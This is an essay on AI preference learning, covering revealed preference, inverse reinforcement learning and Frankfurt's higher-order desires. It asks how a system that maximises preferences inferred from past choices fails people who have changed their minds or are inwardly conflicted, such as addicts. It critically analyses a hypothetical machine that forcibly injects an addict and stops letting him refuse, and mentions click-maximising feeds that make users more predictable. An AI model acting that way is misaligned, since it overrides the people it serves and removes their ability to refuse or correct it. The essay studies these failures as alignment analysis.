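# AI systems that maximise preferences learned from past choices, and how they fail when the person now wants something else

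## How a machine comes to treat past behaviour as its goal

Preference learning is a family of artificial intelligence methods in which a system works out what a person wants from what they have done, then acts to bring it about. A music service that queues songs based on a listener's history does a simple version of this. A household robot that watched its owner for a month, then began ordering groceries and setting the thermostat without asking, would do a more ambitious one. These methods exist because people find it very hard to write down everything they want, while their daily choices provide a lot of evidence about it. But past behaviour can be a poor guide to what a person wants now, because they may have changed since or may have kept doing something while wishing to stop. A system that maximises the preferences it has learned will then competently pursue something the person does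 not want.

### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made this idea into a programme for AI in general. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which draws on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, gives three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. It is at first uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

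Russell offers these as a replacement for what he calls the standard model, in which designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. That works for chess, but outside such closed settings designers will almost never state the objective completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed objective also has reason to ensure in advance that it succeeds, by acquiring resources and blocking anyone who might interfere. His example from current technology is the social media feed, where an algorithm that maximises clicks can score better by making its users more predictable than by serving the tastes they arrived with.

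Uncertainty helps only under a condition. If the machine could never learn more, it could average over all the objectives it thinks possible and maximise the average, which is a fixed objective again. As Russell points out, that shortcut fails once further evidence can arrive while the machine is running, because a person's correction then carries information about the objective itself. (He and his colleagues study this in the assistance game, a model in which a machine serves a person's goals without knowing them and must learn them from the person.)

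Russell's first principle makes human preferences the machine's goal, and his third treats behaviour as evidence about those preferences. He does not equate preferences with behaviour, and he lists among the open problems how to decide for someone whose preferences change over time. But a machine cannot observe preferences directly, so it needs a rule for inferring them from behaviour, and any error in that rule becomes part of what the machine pursues. The simplest such rule, that people prefer what they choose, is much older than AI.

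### Revealed preference

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding consumer theory on that rule. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, economists of the time explained purchases by utility, which most of them thought nobody could measure, and Samuelson wanted to work from prices and purchases, which an observer can see. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another cost less, the shopper has revealed a preference for the first. More loosely, a revealed preference is whatever an observer infers that a person prefers because they chose it over an available alternative. A stated preference is what the person says they prefer.

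Under Samuelson's rule, a shopper who buys basket X when Y is cheaper, and later buys Y when X is cheaper, cannot be maximising any single utility function (a rule that gives each basket a number, higher for better). The same is true of longer loops, such as buying X when Y is cheaper, Y when Z is cheaper and Z when X is cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite set of purchases contains no such loop, there is a continuous utility function, rising with the quantity of goods, under which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford (the full theorem is in Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah's 2024 paper, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). An economist can therefore check whether someone's purchases are consistent with maximising a utility function and, if they are, construct one that fits.

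How much this establishes depends on what "preference" means. On the strongest reading that Beck distinguishes, a preference in economics is just a pattern in choices, so "she chose against her preference" makes no sense. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, defends the position against the common objection that the method implicitly relies on mental states. One attraction of the view is that economists do not have to take sides in disputes about psychology. Beck is unpersuaded, and retells Thoma's own example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly.

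Even without false beliefs, a person can choose consistently and still choose badly. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine a person whose happiness can be measured perfectly, but who always picks the option that makes him least happy because of a fault in his "operating system". His choices contain no loops, so a utility function fits them exactly, but it ranks his options in the reverse order of how happy they make him. Amartya Sen made a broader complaint in "Rational Fools" (1977), in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). He objected that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to describe his choices, reflect his interests, represent his welfare and sum up his idea of what he should do. Sen wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool."

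Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking outside them, to the chooser's aims, values or norms. In his example, a polite guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two but declines when it holds one. The guest is consistently following the norm of not taking the last apple, but judged by the choices alone, he seems to prefer both an apple to nothing and nothing to an apple.

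The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want, but Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that people do not always report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. People usually give something up when they make a choice but may give up nothing by stating a preference, so there is a real case for trusting choices over statements. Franklin and colleagues also report that companies have largely dropped recommendation systems that use ratings, because ratings predict users' behaviour less well. This is weaker evidence for relying on behaviour than it looks, because data about behaviour will tend to predict behaviour better whether or not the behaviour is what people want.

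### From choices to numbers

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technique AI researchers use to turn behaviour into a goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the machine finds behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the problem by inferring the reward function from the behaviour. In a situation the person never faced, a copy of their past behaviour is of little use, but a reward function still ranks the options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites self-driving cars as a success of this technique, since engineers have inferred reward functions from expert drivers and used them to steer vehicles through unfamiliar surroundings.

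Ng and Russell saw at once that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives every outcome the same number fits all behaviour whatever, because then nothing the person does is a mistake. (The same thing happens in economics, where a constant utility function is compatible with any set of purchases, which is why Afriat's theorem requires utility to rise with quantity.) So researchers must add assumptions about how wants produce actions. The usual one is the noisily rational choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality: people mostly pick the option they value more, and the larger the difference in value, the rarer their errors. With two options, A and B, it reads

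P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(U(A) − U(B))))

Here U(A) and U(B) are the values of options A and B to the person, and b measures how reliably the person picks the better one. When b = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option. As b grows, the person picks the better option more often, approaching every time.

Suppose Ana goes to bed each night with a phone and a novel within reach, and over 100 nights she picks up the phone on 80. Setting P to 0.8 gives exp(−b(U(phone) − U(novel))) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so b(U(phone) − U(novel)) is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If b is 1, the phone is worth 1.39 units more to Ana than the novel. A robot that maximises U when choosing which of the two to lay out for her will lay out the phone every night, including the one night in five when she would have read.

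At 99 nights out of 100, the inferred difference rises to about 4.6. At 100 out of 100, no finite number fits best, and the estimate grows without limit unless the designer builds in the assumption that enormous differences are unlikely. The method therefore infers a stronger preference from a more consistent habit, and it can produce the same figure whether the person acts from compulsion or devotion.

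The data also fix only the product of b and the difference in value. If b is 2, the phone is worth 0.69 more. If b is −1, the phone is worth 1.39 *less*, and Ana, like the person Rubinstein and Salant describe, reliably picks the worse option. All three readings fit her 100 nights equally well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the last one. The designer has to assume that b is positive, because Ana's behaviour cannot show it.

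The formula can cover what people say as well as what they do. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same idea to a person who compares two options for a robot, pushes its arm away or switches it off. Researchers also use it for stated comparisons, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chat assistants on people's judgements of which answer is better. Ana's complaint at breakfast that she never reads any more could therefore also count as evidence, if the designer chose to include it.

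The model does leave out regular error. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the standard behavioural assumptions as versions of "noisily optimal" and concludes that they are false in most real situations. They are also more demanding than "noisy" suggests, because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the value of every option exactly and only then choose with some randomness. The model can treat a slip that Ana makes on a few scattered nights as noise, but if she makes it on most nights, the model has no way to count it as a slip and records it in the reward function as what she wants.

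### Wanting, and wanting to be moved

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced terms in 1971 that can describe what might be wrong with that inference, and lecture notes from Pomona College collect his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. Ana has two at bedtime, one to scroll and one to read. The effective desire, which Frankfurt calls the will, is the one that moves her to act, and on 80 nights it is the desire to scroll. A second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because it is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

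Lecture notes from MIT use a case about charity to distinguish second-order desires from second-order volitions. Someone may wish she wanted to give away all her money, because the desire would show that she is an excellent person, and still be horrified at the thought of acting on it. She has the second-order desire without the volition. If Ana wants her desire to read to be the one she acts on at bedtime, she has a second-order volition, and on most nights her will goes against it.

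Frankfurt called a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a *wanton*, and gave animals and small children as examples. A wanton may be torn between two desires but does not care which one prevails. A reward function fitted to Ana's 100 nights would be the same if she were a wanton, because what she picks up shows only her effective desires.

Her record could also mislead for a different reason. Suppose Ana scrolled happily for those 100 nights and this morning lost all interest in the phone. This is a change of mind, in which her present preference differs from a real preference she used to have. In an inner conflict, the mismatch exists at a single time, because she acts on a desire while wishing not to be moved by it. In either case her present wish, meaning what she now wants the system to do, may be for the novel, and she might ask for it in the same words.

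A change of mind and an inner conflict call for different repairs. After a change of mind, Ana's next free choices will show her new preference, so a system that gives more weight to recent nights will catch up, provided it still offers her the novel. In an inner conflict, giving more weight to recent nights won't help, because she keeps picking up the phone and the new data make the system more confident in its error. The system has to use evidence other than her bedtime choices, such as what she says at breakfast or whether she pays for an app that locks the phone at ten.

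Real cases can combine a change of mind with an inner conflict. Ana may once have been content to be a person who scrolls and now dislike it, though her desire to scroll is as strong as ever. Her second-order volition has changed but her first-order desire has not, so her change of mind has created an inner conflict. Other people say they want to read more without having changed their minds or feeling any conflict. They like the idea of reading, as the would-be donor likes the idea of generosity, but they would be annoyed to find the phone gone, so the 80 nights are a better guide to what they want than what they say.

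### Gabriel's list of targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six answers to the question of what a machine should serve. These answers lead to different actions even when a robot is only deciding what to put on a bedside table. Suppose Ana, who is conflicted, has told her robot at breakfast to put the novel by her pillow from now on.

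| Target | The machine does | At Ana's bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | the novel, and the phone too if she left it there |
| Expressed intentions | what she means by it | the novel, with the phone out of reach |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | the phone |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | probably the novel, if knowing more would change what she wants |
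| Interest or well-being | what is best for her | whichever lets her sleep, perhaps neither |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or society defines that | depends on the principle; respect for her autonomy favours the novel |

Gabriel acknowledges that using revealed preferences has some advantages. The data are accessible, economists have studied the approach for decades, and a machine that uses it can respond in real time without waiting for orders. His practical objections are that many reward functions fit the same behaviour and that people's choices provide little evidence about rare situations, such as emergencies, which may matter most.

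Gabriel's philosophical objection is that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what a machine does. He gives three reasons. First, people prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction, a wish to hurt themselves or severe hyperbolic discounting (valuing near rewards so much more than later ones that they abandon a plan when temptation is close). Second, people have preferences about how others live, some of them malicious, and a machine that simply counted these could restrict other people's freedom. Third, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that someone who has lived a life of misfortune may be more easily reconciled to deprivation, so a machine that gave such people only what they had learned to ask for would entrench the injustice.

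Gabriel argues that using informed preferences does not solve the problem, because a fully informed and rational person can still want something self-destructive. He favours principles that combine some direction by the user with limits the user did not set. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), he and Geoff Keeling treat alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society.

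Gabriel treats addiction as a harm, which is a different problem from inner conflict. A mountaineer who knows the risks and is glad that his love of climbing motivates him has a preference that may kill him, but he isn't conflicted about it. Ana's phone may do her no measurable harm, yet she still wishes she didn't keep choosing it. A machine that set aside revealed preferences only when they were harmful would interfere with the mountaineer and keep giving Ana her phone.

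## The addict whose machine supplies the drug

In *Free Will and Machines*, Kevin Li (2021) applied Frankfurt's terms to Russell's three principles and concluded that a machine built on them could force a drug on an addict who wants to stop. The short essay has no formal model. It sets out the worry about learned preferences plainly, but several steps in its argument need correcting.

### Li's argument

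Russell defines preferences as covering "everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future", and Li takes this to include second-order volitions and desires that a person never acts on. But under Russell's third principle the machine learns about preferences from behaviour. Li argues that behaviour shows only effective desires, so the machine can learn only the preferences people have already acted on.

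Suppose the machine observes an addict who takes the drug every time. He has a strong second-order volition not to take it, but this has never governed what he does, so the machine has no sign of it. It infers that he prefers to take the drug. If it must choose whether to give him the drug, it does, and so satisfies the wrong preference.

Russell's first principle makes this worse because it requires the machine to *maximise* the realisation of preferences. Li points out that putting the drug directly into the man's body would be faster than waiting for him to take it. Offering him the chance to refuse also takes time and resources, and a machine that predicts his answer with certainty gains nothing by offering. It therefore stops offering, and the man can't refuse even on the evening when he would at last have done so.

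That step requires the machine to be almost certain. If it doesn't ask, it avoids the bother of asking but drugs the man against his wishes on the evenings when he would have said no. Suppose it counts the bother as a loss of 1 unit and drugging him against his wishes as a loss of 1,000. Then it should ask as long as it puts the chance of a refusal above one in a thousand. Li's addict has never refused, though, and the noisily rational choice model protects him least when his record is perfect. Li agrees that uncertainty is the remedy, but Russell's second principle requires only that the machine be uncertain at first, while Li wants its uncertainty never to fall below a fixed minimum, which he illustrates with a news feed.

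The injection also depends on Li's unstated assumption that the man wants the drug in his bloodstream and doesn't care how it gets there. Every time he took the drug, he also chose to take it, so his past behaviour cannot show whether he valued having the drug or choosing to take it, and a machine that treats the two as the same has no evidence for doing so.

Li calls the result a violation of free will in Frankfurt's sense, which isn't quite right. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes freedom of action, roughly the freedom to do what one wants, from freedom of the will, the freedom to want what one wants to want. An addict whose craving always overcomes his desire to refrain lacks freedom of the will even without the machine. If one evening his desire to refrain becomes strong enough that he would act on it, he has the will he wants, and a machine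 that injects him anyway takes away his freedom of action.

The injection is just as bad under either description, but the remedy depends on which one applies. A machine that always lets the man refuse protects his freedom of action. That is all he needs if he has changed his mind and can act on it. If the craving still controls him, he will keep taking the drug even though the machine lets him refuse.

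### The unwilling addict and the willing one

Frankfurt describes two addicts with the same physiological condition and equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he thinks might free him from it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his desire for the drug began to fade, he would try to renew it.

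If a machine recorded only doses, its records for the two men could be identical. Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict, in his view, takes it freely and may be morally responsible for doing so, even though he could not have done otherwise. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, defends this verdict, arguing that neither man controls what he does but only the willing addict expresses himself in doing it. If they are right, a count of doses leaves out the fact that decides whether we should blame a man for taking the drug, and that fact surely also bears on whether a machine should give it to him.

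But Frankfurt's descriptions also count against Li's claim that a machine has "no possibility" of learning about desires that people have not acted on. The two addicts behave alike only in taking the drug. The unwilling addict tries everything to stop, so he will presumably flush his supply down the toilet, ring a clinic or ask a friend to look after his money, while the willing addict does none of this. When the unwilling addict rings the clinic, his desire to be rid of the drug has moved him to act, so it is an effective desire, and a machine that observes the call can learn of it. Li's conclusion therefore holds for a machine that does not observe such actions. It may also hold for an addict who has fought for years and given up, because he can look much like a man who is content.

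A man who flushes his pills may have a second-order volition, or he may be one of Frankfurt's wantons, whose desire to avoid the drug happened to be the stronger one that morning. The distinction is essential to a philosopher, but a machine deciding whether to hand over the drug doesn't need to settle it, because in either case there is evidence that the man does not simply want the drug.

### Asking him

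An obvious objection is that the machine could ask the addict what they want. The answer would also be behaviour, since the wording of Russell's third principle doesn't exclude speech, and Russell treats a person's correction as information about the machine's objective. Li accepts that the answer would be behaviour that indicates a second-order volition, but he has two responses to the objection.

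One defence of Li's claim is that as soon as the addict says he wants to stop, his second-order volition has moved him to act and has therefore become an effective first-order desire, so the machine is still learning only effective desires. This keeps the claim true, but if telling the machine counts, the machine can learn how the addict feels about his craving, which Li said it could not do. It is also a doubtful reading of Frankfurt. The addict speaks because he wants to tell the machine something. His desire to refrain from the drug is still ineffective if he takes the drug an hour later.

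Li's other response is that no machine can ask about everything, so it will always miss some wishes that a person has not acted on. The same is true of friends and doctors. This is also a much weaker claim than the one he began with, since the machine would miss only some wishes, and it is fairly obvious what to ask an addict.

It is still unclear how much weight the machine should give the addict's answer. It has one sentence from him and a long record of choices that conflict with it, and sentences about desires are easy to misread. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug, so that he can understand his patients better, but doesn't want to take it. If he told a machine that he wished he wanted the drug, and it gave him some, it might not satisfy any desire he has.

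People can also be wrong about what they wish they wanted. *Stanovich on CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how to tell a smoker who really wishes he preferred not to smoke from one who merely believes it is good to think smoking is bad. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.) The post proposes asking whether smoking is in fact bad, which replaces a question about what the smoker wants with one about what is good for him. A machine that followed this advice would treat the willing and unwilling addicts alike, since the drug affects both their bodies in the same way.

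### Does he have preferences about his preferences?

Philosophers also disagree about what the unwilling addict means when he says he wishes he did not want the drug. In 1974, the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey proposed that the addict has preferences among his own preferences. He prefers taking the drug to refraining, but he would rather have the opposite preference. These are consistent, because the first is about what to do this evening and the second is about which preferences to have. On this view, a machine has to learn both how he ranks his options and how he ranks his possible preferences.

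A 2018 reply in the philosophy journal *Noûs* rejected this model, arguing that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational person must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If so, Jeffrey's formula can describe only someone who is not minimally rational, and the unwilling addict needs a different explanation.

Someone might accept that conclusion because preferences usually lead to choices. If the addict really prefers D, preferring D gets him D, while preferring R would get him R, which he likes less. By his own ranking, he is better off with the preference he has.

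This reasoning assumes that he cares only about whether he takes the drug. He may also care about the craving, which is unpleasant, expensive and hard to live with. Suppose he values an evening with the craving and the drug at 5, an evening with the craving and no drug at 2, and an evening with neither at 8. Then he prefers the drug whenever he has the craving, but he would rather not have the craving. One ordinary ranking covers both facts without any preferences about preferences. A machine that learned this ranking would calculate that withholding the drug tonight takes him from 5 to 2, while helping him lose the craving would eventually take him to 8.

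That may describe many people who want to quit, but not Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He wants to refrain tonight even while he has the craving, so his ranking would have to put refraining above taking the drug at that moment. When he takes it, he acts against his own ranking. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) allows for this because it separates desiring something from valuing it. Watson's example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value on the injury, not even a small value that other concerns outweigh. If he did sometimes lash out, a machine that fitted a reward function to his matches would infer that he values injuring people to some extent.

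Watson also doubted that second-order volitions deserve any special authority. He argued that they are desires too, so they only add to the number of desires in conflict. In 1980 the philosopher A. C. W. Bethel described someone who wants things like Porsches, wishes he didn't, and concludes that he should get rid of that wish because it is spoiling his fun. A machine that always sided with the second-order desire would act against this person's own conclusion.

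Economists have tried to make such attitudes measurable. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) presents a model in which a person likes having a preference if she likes behaving as though she had it. For the addict, this means comparing how much he values willingly giving up the drug for a clear head with how much he values willingly giving up a clear head for the drug. Ji gives axioms under which such attitudes determine a unique representation, which includes the person's ideal ranking of outcomes. So Li may be wrong that preferences about preferences are out of reach in principle. But a record of doses contains no such comparisons, so a machine with only that record could not use Ji's result.

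### A worked example: 97 evenings out of 100

Much depends on the machine's assumptions, as an invented example shows. A man's machine has offered him the drug on 100 evenings. He took it on 97 and declined on 3, and tonight he says no.

How much weight the machine should give that "no" depends on how often people say it without meaning it. Suppose the record shows that a man who wants the drug says no 3 times in 100, and a man who doesn't want it says no 97 times in 100. Each "no" then multiplies the odds that he doesn't want the drug by 97/3, or about 32. The table gives the chance that he wants no drug tonight under three assumptions about how his past choices relate to his wishes.

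| Assumption | Before he speaks | After one "no" | After a second "no" | If he says "no" once, then takes the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His preference is fixed and his choices reveal it | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| There is a 1% chance that his preference has just flipped | 1% | 25% | 91% | 1% |
| Craving drives his choices, whatever he wishes | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 97% |

If his preference is fixed, every evening he took the drug multiplies the odds that he wants it by 97/3, and every evening he declined divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, the machine ends up with odds of (97/3)^94, or about 10^142 to 1, in favour of the drug. Tonight's "no" reduces this to about 10^140 to 1, so in practice his plea changes nothing. He would have to refuse 94 times in a row to bring the odds back to even.

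Economists have modelled the rising drug use typical of addiction without assuming that preferences change. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), describe a 1977 model by George Stigler and Gary Becker in which people always want "euphoria" and use heroin to produce it. Using heroin makes euphoria harder to produce later, but people still seek nearly as much of it, so they use more and more heroin. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that many models with incompatible interpretations fit the same data, so the fit alone does not show that preferences are stable. They also think heroin probably does change preferences, since it interferes with the nervous system that gives rise to them.

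Suppose the machine allows a 1% chance that the man's preference flipped today. Out of 10,000 evenings like this one, he has changed his mind on 100 and says no on 97 of them. On the other 9,900 he still wants the drug, but he says no on 297 anyway. So when he says no, the chance that he has changed his mind is about 25% (97 out of 394). If he says no again, the chance rises to about 91%.

The second figure is probably too high, because it was calculated as if the two refusals were independent. If he refuses the first time out of bad temper, he may well refuse again for the same reason. Even at 25%, the machine should withhold the drug if forcing it on an unwilling man is more than about three times as bad as leaving a willing man without it for an evening. That seems likely for most drugs, though sudden withdrawal from some, such as alcohol, can be dangerous.

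If craving drives his choices, he would have taken the drug on about 97 evenings whether or not he wished to stop. The record then carries no information about his wishes, so the machine has only its prior assumption about people like him. The table starts with even odds that he wishes to stop. One "no" raises that probability to 97%, and it would raise a starting figure of 10% to 78%, so in both cases his plea is enough to make it likely that he wishes to stop.

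But the machine estimated the reliability of "no" from his choices, and on this assumption his choices are no evidence of how reliable his words are. If addicts who wish to stop say no only twice as often as those who don't, one "no" raises the probability that he wishes to stop from 50% to only 67%. The machine would need separate evidence about when addicts mean what they say.

The last column shows how differently the machine treats a change of mind and an inner conflict. Suppose he says no at six o'clock and takes the drug at nine. If the machine allows only for changes of mind, the dose cancels the refusal, and the estimated chance that he wishes to go without the drug returns to 1%. If it assumes that craving drives his choices, the dose is no evidence of what he wishes, and the estimate stays at 97%.

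Collecting more of the same data would not settle which assumption is right. A record of 970 doses in 1,000 evenings would raise the fixed-preference machine's odds even further, to about 10^1419 to 1, and leave the figures in the other two rows the same. A longer record could give the designer a reason to revise the 1%, because a man with that daily chance of a lasting change of mind would be very unlikely to go 1,000 evenings without one. But if craving produces the same doses whether or not he wishes to stop, the record can't show whether he does, however long it is.

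## What experiments show about addicts' choices and wishes

The story of the addict whose machine supplies the drug assumes that his choices misrepresent what he wants. That assumption is false according to a well-known economic theory and a philosophical account. If they are right, the machine has correctly inferred what he wants, and what he says about wanting to stop is misleading.

### Addiction as a consistent plan

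Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, extended the earlier model by Stigler and Becker, in which heroin users pursue an unchanging taste for euphoria. Their addict looks ahead and maximises his utility over his whole life. His preferences stay the same, but past use leaves behind a stock of lasting effects, which they call "consumption capital". In the simplest version,

utility now = u(y, c, S)

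change in S = c − δS

Here c is how much of the addictive good he consumes now, y is everything else he consumes, S is the stock and δ is the rate at which it fades.

In a harmful addiction, the stock of past use lowers the user's utility, so a given dose satisfies him less than it used to (tolerance). It also raises the value of taking another dose compared with going without (reinforcement). Suppose that for a man who has never used the drug, an evening without it is worth 8 and an evening with it is worth 9. After years of use, an evening without it is worth 2 and an evening with it is worth 5. He is worse off either way, but the drug now adds 3 to his evening instead of 1. If each dose also reduces the value of his later evenings by a total of 2, the newcomer should refuse it and the habitual user should take it, even though they have the same preferences and both take the later harm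 fully into account.

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more later. For the simple utility functions they work with, this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × a > h

where σ is how heavily he discounts the future, a is how much the stock raises the value of another dose, and h is how fast the harm from each further unit of stock grows. Impatient people are therefore more at risk. When the effect is strong enough there is a threshold: above it his use climbs, and below it his use falls to nothing. A spell of stress can push him over the threshold and leave him there once the stress has ended, which is how Becker and Murphy explain why some American soldiers stayed addicted after Vietnam. The theory also explains why people tend to end strong addictions by stopping outright. If each dose makes the next much more valuable, moderate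 use is worse than either heavy use or none.

Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that misery may have led them to the drug, and that they would be "even more unhappy if they were prevented" from having it. They compare heavy drinkers who say they want to stop but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefit exceed the short-term loss. On this reading, an addict who says he wants to stop means that the short-term loss is too great at present, and a machine that withholds a dose imposes that loss on him anyway.

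There is evidence that addicts look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person in the US was 34% lower 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking than it would otherwise have been. *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a study of cigarette taxes, found earlier statistical support for the theory of rational addiction very fragile, but its own test showed smokers cutting down once a state had enacted a tax rise that had not yet taken effect. This is hard to explain if addicts ignore the future. It doesn't show that smokers are content to smoke, because someone who wants to quit but doubts he will manage it also has reason to cut down before the price rises. The theory may also fit some people better than others. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more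 short-sightedly than older and more educated ones.

### A strong appetite like any other

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu, in *Addiction is not an affliction*, describe addiction as a strong preference, similar to other appetites, and as a form of pleasure-seeking. In *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, Savulescu (2010) grants that addicts may be imprudent and have poor self-control, but says the same may be true of people who overdo sugar, gambling, sex or the internet. He regards these failings as part of the human condition, not as a disease.

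In *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), a discussion hosted by the University at Buffalo, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar breaks Savulescu and Foddy's "liberal account" into three claims: addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites; we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying his desire; and we do not know whether he acts autonomously when he takes the drug. Only the first describes what addiction is, while the other two concern our ignorance and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to overrule him. This is the account's main strength, because a machine that ignored a heroin user's choices on the grounds that he had given in to an immediate reward would also have to ignore many other people's choices, such as eating dessert.

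Kershnar thinks addiction requires a loss of control. He imagines a highly disciplined Spartan who craves heroin as badly as any street addict but never takes it. Kershnar thinks the Spartan is not addicted, though he admits that his intuition is less clear than he would like. If he is right, a strong appetite is not enough for addiction. The case also shows that choices can hide a desire as well as exaggerate one, because a reward function fitted to the Spartan's behaviour would include no desire for heroin.

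Lewis (2011), reviewing a book that treats addiction as a choice, calls the dispute between "disease" and "choice" a false dichotomy, since neuroscience can help explain how addicts come to make impulsive choices. According to Lewis, craving that depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, peaks when the drug becomes available. An AI system that learns about a man by offering him the drug therefore collects its evidence when his craving is strongest.

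### Cues, wanting and liking

In 2004 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published a model of addiction in which a person is always in either a "cold" or a "hot" mode. In the cold mode he looks ahead and chooses what he prefers. A cue, such as a familiar street corner, can put him into the hot mode, in which he takes the drug regardless of what he prefers. The more he has used in the past, the more easily this happens. He knows this, so in the cold mode he may avoid the street corner or book himself into a clinic.

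The hot mode changes what an addict's record of choices shows about his preferences. Suppose a man takes the drug on 64 evenings out of 100. The noisily rational choice model puts the scaled difference in value, b(U(drug) − U(no drug)), at ln(64/36), or about 0.6 in the drug's favour. But suppose cues put him in the hot mode on 60 of those evenings, and he took the drug on all 60. On the 40 cold evenings he took it only 4 times. For the cold evenings alone, the formula gives ln(4/36), or about −2.2, so he prefers to go without. This works only if the machine can identify a hot evening by something other than his taking the drug. Otherwise a designer who disapproved of the drug could attribute any dose to the hot mode.

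People can be driven towards a drug without valuing its effects, according to the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge. Their theory of addiction separates "wanting", a drive to seek something, which cues can trigger, from liking, the pleasure it gives. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in certain brain regions never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they still licked their lips normally when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they showed no more sign of enjoying it. Robinson and Berridge argue that in some people, repeated drug use makes this system over-reactive to drug cues for months or years, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines.

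The review's most striking human example is an experiment in which cocaine users could press one of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low to produce any pleasure or measurable effect on the heart. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying the two equally, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a very low dose of morphine that they called a placebo, but would not work for an actual placebo.

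A system trained on the button presses would have predicted these users' choices better than they did themselves, which is a reason to trust behaviour over words. But it is unclear what they would have gained if the system had then supplied the low dose automatically, since they didn't enjoy it and were not aware of wanting it. Foddy and Savulescu's claim that addicts are seeking pleasure does not fit this case. Still, wanting a drug without liking it is not in itself an inner conflict, because a user can do so without wishing to press the other button.

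Some researchers argue that incentive-sensitization theory applies to stimulants such as cocaine but not to opioids, because people can take opioids without involving the dopamine systems on which the theory depends. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it does cover opioids, but acknowledge that this is controversial.

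### The same dose at two prices

An experiment by Gary Badger, George Loewenstein and colleagues shows how much a person's state can alter a choice. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the design. Thirteen people addicted to heroin had stopped using it and were taking buprenorphine, a prescribed substitute. Over eight weeks they made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine that they would receive five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Sometimes they chose just before taking that day's dose, while craving it, and sometimes just after.

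Addicts valued an extra dose to be received later at a median of $60 when they were craving and $35 when they were not. When craving, they valued an extra dose they could have immediately at a median of $75.

The gap between $60 and $35 is a problem for Becker and Murphy's theory. Both are prices for the same dose on the same future day, and how much a person needs it that day should hardly depend on whether he was asked just before or just after today's dose. Someone following a consistent plan would name the same price both times, so at least one of the two must be a mistake. A machine that fitted a reward function to either set of choices would record an effect of the person's state at the time as a lasting preference.

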